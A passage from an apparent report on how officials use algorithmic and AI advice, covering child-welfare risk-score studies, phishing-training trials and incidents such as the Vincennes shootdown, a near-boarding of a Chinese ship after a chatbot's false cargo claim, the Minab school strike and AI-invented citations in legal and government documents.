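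| What the worker saw | Odds of an investigation, compared with similar cases scored correctly | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Score too high | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Flag shown by mistake (41 cases) | 2.4 times | 0.3 times |

The first row reflects well on the workers. The fault did not affect families at random, and those whose scores were too low turned out to be in more trouble than even their corrected scores suggested. Workers investigated these families more often, and the investigators more often found a reason to act. In the last row, by contrast, mistaken flags seem to have led workers to investigate families who didn't need it. That would be a commission error, though 41 cases are too few to be sure.

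Families the tool wrongly failed to flag were about as likely to be investigated as families it flagged. Most of the unflagged families still had a high score on the screen, which makes this result less impressive. Only about one in ten had a displayed score that was off by more than five points.

Workers took some account of the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 77% of the families who met the threshold for a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the families who did not, down from 61%.

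### What let workers correct the scores

The call workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's own records, neither of which the fault affected. Many had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not test each factor separately.

The workers apparently did not know about the fault, since the county discovered it only later. They still corrected for it, much as a housing caseworker who always opens the payroll record would catch the shared-name error without having heard of it. The Allegheny result is therefore evidence for giving officials independent information and the skill to use it. It does not show that knowing how a system fails reduces errors.

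Newer staff may lack that skill. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers made decisions that matched the tool's scores more closely than did senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. But the senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation, even in cases with the same score. Some of those investigations may have been unnecessary, so the result doesn't show which group made fewer errors.

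### How workers taught themselves the tool's limits

Five years after the launch, most Allegheny workers still knew little about what went into the score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers had learned how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone explaining which facts it used. The tool's designers and administrators deliberately withheld this information because they feared that workers who knew more would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

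So the workers tested the tool informally, without planning the tests or tallying the results. They guessed the score before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran it twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's history affected the score.

Many of the workers' inferences about the score were correct. They worked out that repeated reports raise it, so they discounted high scores when separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. But several wrongly believed that having more people on a report always raised the score, when in fact additional children lower it. One worker told the researchers that the current allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw it rise.

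Nobody checked whether what officials had worked out for themselves about the system led to better decisions. Discounting the score in a custody dispute is sensible if the reports are malicious but dangerous if one of them is true.

Some workers also said they had accepted flags against their own judgement to avoid attention. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flags. The pressure to accept flags may help explain the pattern in the 41 mistaken ones. Training can't remove that pressure, but a county could review a random sample of accepted flags as closely as it reviews overrides.

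*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how the researchers then began to design training materials with the workers. One difficulty was that the tool predicts events up to two years ahead, while workers worry about whether a child is safe now, and nobody had clearly explained to them how to combine the two.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment in which novices practised on child maltreatment cases with AI predictions. The pace was faster than in the job, and nothing was at stake. The novices came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers, and their explanations drew on details in the written case that were not available to the model.

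The researchers chose this measure because most such cases have no agreed right answer. Its weakness is that novices who learn to resemble experienced workers also pick up their mistakes. If senior staff investigate too many families, successful trainees will too.

### Following the children to hospital

A randomised trial in Colorado came closer to measuring real harm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. They could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the households, chosen at random. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment.

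To check whether the decisions were good, the researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They counted visits associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries, self-harm and preventable emergencies, starting 30 days after the first report. These records don't depend on what the child protection service believed. But children are also injured in accidents, so a hospital visit shows only that maltreatment is more likely.

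Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen in advance which kinds of visit to include, but not how to combine them. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but this analysis was also not planned in advance.

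The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past, which left them more attention for what had changed. The researchers estimated that following the score automatically would probably have worked less well.

Before the trial, the county trained its workers with examples of when not to follow the score. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, though state law would still require an investigation. A child with a long history would get a high score even if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse. This amounted to failure-mode training, and it may have contributed to the good result. But the same trained workers handled both groups of families, so the trial measured the effect of the score, not the training.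 The study of physicians in Pakistan had the same limitation, because all of them had taken the same course.

### Knowing the limits and using them as an excuse

Training about a tool's limits can also give staff reasons to dismiss it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Every caseworker had taken a compulsory three-hour course, which explained that the score came from historical records, ignored the current report and did not dictate a decision.

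Caseworkers remembered the lesson about history. When a score conflicted with the team's view, they kept their decision and explained that the tool gave too much weight to the past or lacked context. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the service had already looked into them. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome.

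Nobody questioned a score when it agreed with the team, even though a score that doesn't take the current report into account lacks that information whether or not the team agrees with it. Dutch police officers likewise trusted a system's recommendations when these matched their intuition. A trainer could address this by giving teams cases in which the score and their first impression agree and are both wrong.

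Other parts of the course had less effect. Some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the materials, and teams wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records. Teams discussed the score but never the probability displayed beside it. The top score, 20, meant a 35% chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, so most children with that score would not be removed in that time.

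Eiermann and colleagues had no data on what later happened to the children, so the dismissals may have been right. They found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but their estimate was imprecise. A score ten points higher could have raised the odds of an investigation by as much as 80% or cut them by more than half.

The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast with the hospital trial. Teams in Douglas County looked at the score after reaching an initial decision, while teams in the trial saw it after someone had read out the report and before they deliberated. Forming a view first should protect people from wrong advice, but it also makes right advice easier to dismiss, so it may lower a and raise r in the error formula.

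*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) suggests that early results may not last. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that teams could see a tool's scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study used this difference to estimate the tool's effect from about 130,000 records. Access to the scores somewhat reduced investigations of low-risk families, mostly in the first months, and the effect then faded.

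They judged the scores partly by whether a child was later removed from home. That is a poor test of the workers' decisions, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal. The records also lacked morning and afternoon labels for the period before the launch, which weakens the comparison. Vaithianathan also leads the research programme behind several of these tools. Still, the fading suggests that an agency can misjudge the effect of a tool or a course if it measures only the first weeks.

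### Judges and face recognition

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people had sometimes miscalculated the sentences recommended to judges. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh, so, like the Allegheny workers, they corrected errors mainly in one direction.

Errors are harder to identify when judges use risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. Several American jurisdictions expected the scores to reduce jailing sharply. Fogliato and colleagues report that this rarely happened, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores. In one study, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That is evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show which overrides were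 mistakes. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to reject a low score.

Face recognition records have a similar gap, in the matches that officers dismiss. If police or border officers stop someone because of a match, an identity check usually shows whether the software was right, but if they dismiss the match, the person walks on and nobody finds out. To measure both error rates, a force could put volunteers on the watchlist, have them pass the cameras during an ordinary shift, and record which correct matches its officers reject. If half of the officers first had a lesson on the software's typical false matches, the exercise would also test the lesson's effect.

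### The missing comparison

None of these field studies compares the errors of officials who had learned how a system fails with those of colleagues who had not, or measures errors before and after training. The Colorado workers had all received training, and the Allegheny workers had all received very little. The findings about training therefore offer clues to how it might work, but cannot be used to estimate how many errors it prevents.

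Part of the reason is that mistaken flags are rare. The Allegheny fault produced 41 in 17 months, or between two and three a month. If the county had trained half of its workers, and training had cut the share of mistaken flags leading to an investigation from 57% to 40%, researchers would have needed about 130 mistaken flags in each group to detect the difference reliably. Collecting that many would have taken nine years, and the county would have changed the model several times by then. An agency that wants an answer sooner has to plant errors, as in a reliance drill.

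Airport security services routinely test screeners with planted threats, because real bombs in hand luggage are far too rare to show how good a screener is. During normal work, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Because the service planted the threat, it knows the right answer and can compare the same screener's performance before and after a course. The method is also well suited to measuring errors in the use of AI advice, but the results for screeners apply less well to officials. A screener looks for a forbidden object and has only the picture to examine, whereas an official has to doubt a plausible recommendation and look for evidence against it. Checking a bag takes seconds and checking a benefits file may take half an hour, so an office could run far fewer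 tests. Screeners who improve may also have learned to recognise the stock of fake images.

Research on phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links, has measured the effect of training directly. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) noted that training companies claimed improvements without reporting controlled experiments, and that in earlier studies the knowledge had lasted between a few days and a few months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, published by Ho, Mirian and colleagues in 2025, reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails, so they knew every click was a mistake. Training reduced failures by only 1.7%, according to Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, and 56% of employees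 clicked at least one bad link, according to SC Media UK's *Research*. People who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than the rest, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. Everyone had to take that course, so this finding compares recent training with older training, not with no training.

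The annual phishing course resembles the general AI literacy training that many rules call for, and its poor record is a reason to doubt that a yearly AI module will prevent many errors. But phishing is in some ways a harder problem than faulty software. Fraudsters change their emails to get past whatever people have learned, while software that confuses applicants with the same name will keep doing so until someone fixes it. Phishing emails also reach employees who are busy with something else, whereas judging the software's recommendation is part of a caseworker's job. Lessons about a specific, stable fault could therefore work better than the phishing trial suggests. This argument is weakest for language models, because their errors are less stable.

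## Accidents and near misses in official use of AI

Accident reports cover very few decisions, whereas the field studies of risk scores and phishing followed thousands of routine ones. But the harm in an accident can be severe, and an inquiry may establish what people saw and what their training had covered. Some accounts come from official inquiries, and others from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

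### Patriot missiles and the USS Vincennes

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared the US Army's use of the Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's use of a similar system, Aegis. Both are older than today's AI and classify objects by programmed rules about speed, position and radio signals. Either can recommend a target for a person to approve, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

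During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The software had misclassified the aircraft as missiles. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system only recommended targets, and a person confirmed the wrong one.

Patriot operators had learned to trust the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot had also gained a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures and found fault with the displays, the software and how the Army operated the system.

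Operators might have been more careful if they had known how often friendly aircraft triggered missile alarms. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every enemy missile, and the software mistakes one flight in 1,000 for a missile. Even if it detects every real missile, half of its missile alarms will be false. But an operator who knows this still has only moments to decide, and waiting could be fatal if the missile is real. Knowing about the failure mode would plausibly have saved lives only if operators also had a fast way to confirm an identification, such as a second radar or a line to headquarters.

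The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each object that Aegis tracks, and they can identify objects by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment used to query aircraft for identification may be faulty.

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported it as a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

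It is unclear whether the crew rejected the correct information or never took it in. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe a rejection, but in the 2024 comparison the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". If they rejected it, training that increased their suspicion of Aegis could have made matters worse. If they never took it in, they resembled the students in the Berlin simulator who opened the right readings and still missed the contradiction.

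The Navy's 1988 inquiry described a further mistake, which knowledge of the equipment might have prevented. An operator attributed a military identification code to the airliner, but the code could have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the equipment was still receiving signals from there. An operator who knew about this fault would have had a reason to query the airliner again, which takes seconds. A second query would not have corrected the mistake about the airliner's altitude.

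The 1991 manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it does not show what the Vincennes crew had learned. It does show that a lesson about failures can be dangerous if it gives the wrong advice about what to do next. When time is short and an aircraft has not given the correct response, the manual states, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who understood that the equipment is unreliable could still follow this rule and fire on an airliner.

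These cases do not show which service's approach is safer. The Vincennes killed far more people, but mainly because it hit a full airliner. A comparison would also need to count how many objects each system misidentified and what share of those mistakes its operators caught.

### The Chinese ship

The near-interception of the Chinese ship began with a single analyst. CNN's account, by Lillis and Cohen, relies on four unnamed people. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Those sources described the following events:

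1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
2. The analyst did not notice the mistake, and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
3. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready, and two said aircraft were already in the air.
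4. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding.

One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. CNN also could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.

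The failure mode is also uncertain. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the chatbot made up its conclusion. If so, an analyst who knew that chatbots invent facts could have searched the cargo list for the nuclear parts and found nothing. But if the chatbot misread a real entry, such as an industrial part that also has nuclear uses, the same search would have found that entry and might have reassured the analyst, so catching the mistake would have required someone who knew the goods.

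The published accounts do not cover whether the analyst had received any AI training. By 2026 it was widely known that chatbots invent facts, so the analyst may well have heard this and still accepted the answer, as many of the warned students in the Berlin experiments did. The answer also drew on two kinds of intelligence, which could have made it seem that two sources had independently confirmed the cargo.

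Even commanders who understood chatbot errors well would have had little reason to look for one, because the report seemed to be an analyst's own work. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. If the report had labeled the finding as AI-generated and linked each claim to the original intelligence, commanders could have used whatever they knew about such errors. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

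Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces long passages from CNN, says only that officials "dug deeper" shortly before the operation. Their reason matters because if officials always examine the evidence before boarding a ship, the final safeguard worked, although late, but if somebody happened to be suspicious, a similar report could get through next time. Either way, the people who stopped the operation did so by going back to the underlying intelligence, and they may not have known beforehand that AI was involved.

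### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). President Trump initially blamed Iran.

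Erfan's newsletter, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The newsletter's headline goes further than the officials did. They named AI as only one of several causes, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

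The most specific explanation is outdated data. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. Software that worked as designed could have passed on that mistake. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Its denial is compatible with the outdated-data explanation, but not with a claim that the software introduced the error.

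A third company's product, Anthropic's AI model Claude, may also have played a part, as Maven reportedly ran it at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). If a developer does not know how its model contributed, officers who use the combined system may struggle to learn which component fails and when.

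Officers almost certainly knew already that old records can be wrong, but they needed to see that this record was old and to have a recent image to compare it with. If the system showed a target's location without the date of the evidence, an officer who knew about the problem in general would have had to investigate every target. Training would have been most useful to the people who maintained the records, or to a planner who could refuse any target without a recent image.

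Press reports citing US officials also describe ignored warnings. If those reports are right, someone in the organisation already knew enough to raise a concern, and training that person further would not have helped. The organisation would have needed a rule that no strike goes ahead until someone has resolved any warning about it.

The pace of the campaign may have made checking harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If comparing a target's record with recent images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up.

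However, a school is a fixed site, and planners could have checked such sites before the war began, so the speed of the first day is only a partial explanation. The reported staffing cuts may have mattered more, because staff have to do these checks in advance. Even carefully maintained records would have left some risk at this scale. If one record in 1,000 were dangerously out of date, a month of strikes at that pace would include about 13 such targets.

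The Pentagon had still not released its internal review as of 20 September 2026, according to Erfan. Without the review's findings, the outdated record is the best-supported explanation, but outsiders cannot tell how much reliance on AI contributed. Investigators could help settle this by finding out whether analysts using the older, slower procedure would have looked at newer images of the site.

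### The senators' request

In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of the Minab strike and the Chinese ship episode. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They wanted unrestricted access for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, and more public disclosure of the findings.

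The letter does not confirm either account. The senators relied on press reports and gave no further details of the incidents. They also criticised the Pentagon's push for faster deployment, so the letter is part of that dispute as well as a request for facts.

Their standard for intelligence is that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". An agency can aim for this but cannot prove it has succeeded. It could more easily verify that every important claim in a report has a source, and that a second analyst has read it. A rule requiring these checks would probably have exposed the error about the ship's cargo, but not the one in Minab, where the source was out of date.

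The senators also asked whether there had been other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting that were not made public. The answer could be more useful than another account of the two known cases, because it could include errors that trained staff caught.

### Prosecutors, police and government reports

Civilian officials make mistakes similar to those of missile crews, even though they usually have more time to check AI output and can often verify the facts with a quick search.

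In autumn 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing false statements in four criminal cases over two months, after using generative AI to write or proofread them. One case involved a petition to release a man from jail. The district attorney has acknowledged the mistakes. In August 2026, an appeals court appointed a judge to investigate the mistakes and consider sanctions (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*).

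The causes of the errors are less certain than the errors themselves. Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, said in a sworn declaration that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI but that the office had no policy or training on it. She also cited poor health, a heavier workload and the loss of experienced colleagues. Maxwell made the declaration to argue against sanctions, so she had an interest in blaming the office. The office did not immediately respond to Johnson's request for comment.

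Knowing that an AI proofreading tool can add false material could plausibly have prevented many of these errors. A lawyer may know that chatbots invent court decisions when asked to write, and still assume that asking one to proofread is safe. Someone who knew the risk would compare the two versions and look up anything new, and prosecutors can look up a court decision in minutes. But AI may not have caused all of the errors, because Maxwell says in her declaration that she cannot be certain which ones came from her own drafting.

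Maxwell also said that her supervisor stopped her from immediately reporting the mistakes to the court, the defence lawyers and the defendants. If so, the office may also have missed a chance to warn other prosecutors, who could have learned about the failure mode from a real error in a colleague's filing.

Invented references have appeared in government documents in several countries. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. A well-known example is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government about software used to penalise welfare claimants. After the report was published in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported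 in October 2025 that Deloitte had issued a corrected version disclosing the use of generative AI and had agreed to repay part of its fee.

The officials who received the report could have found the problem themselves. If a report has 140 references and ten are invented, an official who looks up 20 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the ten. At two minutes per reference, this takes 40 minutes. An official who knows that language models invent references has a reason to do this check. A rule requiring it would work even when a supplier does not mention that it used AI.

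In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England supplied intelligence in support of a decision to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The intelligence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot.

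Anyone who doubted the match could have looked for the result online. The chief constable could not have warned his officers about Copilot's failures while he believed that they did not use such tools. Better knowledge of those failures might still not have changed the decision, because the false match was only one piece of the evidence. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for information to support a ban it already favoured, and officers doing that have little reason to question an answer that helps their case.

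In the British Post Office scandal, the people who suspected the system had no power to correct it. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Many of them knew they had not taken the missing money, but could not see enough of the system's records to prove it was wrong. Post Office managers and prosecutors preferred to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. The people who decided whether to prosecute needed to understand software faults and to have a duty to investigate the software before accusing anyone. Teaching the branch managers about such faults would have achieved little.

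### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Incident reports cannot establish an error rate, because they include neither the total number of errors nor the number of decisions in which an error could have occurred. There is no public count of the intelligence reports that analysts have written with AI, so the mistake involving the Chinese ship could be one serious error in 100 reports or one in 100,000. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

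Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that "hundreds of incidents" have occurred where organisations deployed AI or other automated systems without adequate training, clear information or policies. They cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Their figure shows that such failures are not isolated, but many organisations may have neglected training without a reported incident, and others may have had one despite training people well.

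Incident counts alone cannot show whether training reduces errors, because incident rates also depend on how many decisions trained and untrained staff made. Suppose a database contains 12 incidents, nine of them involving untrained staff. If the two groups made equal numbers of AI-assisted decisions, untrained staff had three times the trained group's rate of reported incidents. If untrained staff made three-quarters of the decisions, the rates were the same. If they made nine-tenths, their rate was a third of the trained group's.

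Training also changes how many of their errors people report. Suppose untrained staff make 100 errors and notice and report 20, while trained staff doing the same amount of work make 50 and notice and report 30. The trained group makes half as many errors but reports 50% more. An agency that judged its training by the number of reports would conclude that the training had failed.

Secrecy and publicity distort the count further. The military can classify its mistakes, while prosecutors' mistakes appear in court filings that opponents have a reason to check. A dramatic near miss can also produce many articles. Schuler, The Maritime Executive, Slashdot and Feng all relied on the same CNN investigation, so their articles do not independently confirm it. To measure an error rate, an agency would have to log every AI-assisted decision, check a random sample against the original evidence, and record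 which staff had received training.

### What failed in each case

Even without a rate, the cases show where training could have made a difference. It was most likely to help in Nevada County and with the Deloitte report, where people could have checked the facts quickly once they knew to look. In Minab, better-informed users would probably also have needed fresher data. In the table, "yes" means the evidence points to a problem of that kind, "perhaps" means it is plausible or someone has alleged it, and "no" means published accounts give little sign of it. The judgements for the 2026 military cases could change if investigators publish their findings.

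| Case | Main evidence | User knowledge | Time to check | Access to underlying evidence | Data upkeep | Organisational rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Official review | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Official inquiry | Perhaps | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unnamed sources | Perhaps | No | Yes, for commanders | No | Yes |
| Minab school, 2026 | Unnamed officials; role of AI disputed | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
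| Nevada County, 2025 | Errors admitted; causes alleged | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| Deloitte report, 2025 | Corrected report | Perhaps | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| West Midlands Police, 2025 | Chief constable's letter and inspectorate | Perhaps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Post Office (not AI) | Court rulings | Yes, among prosecutors | No | Yes, for branch managers | No | Yes |
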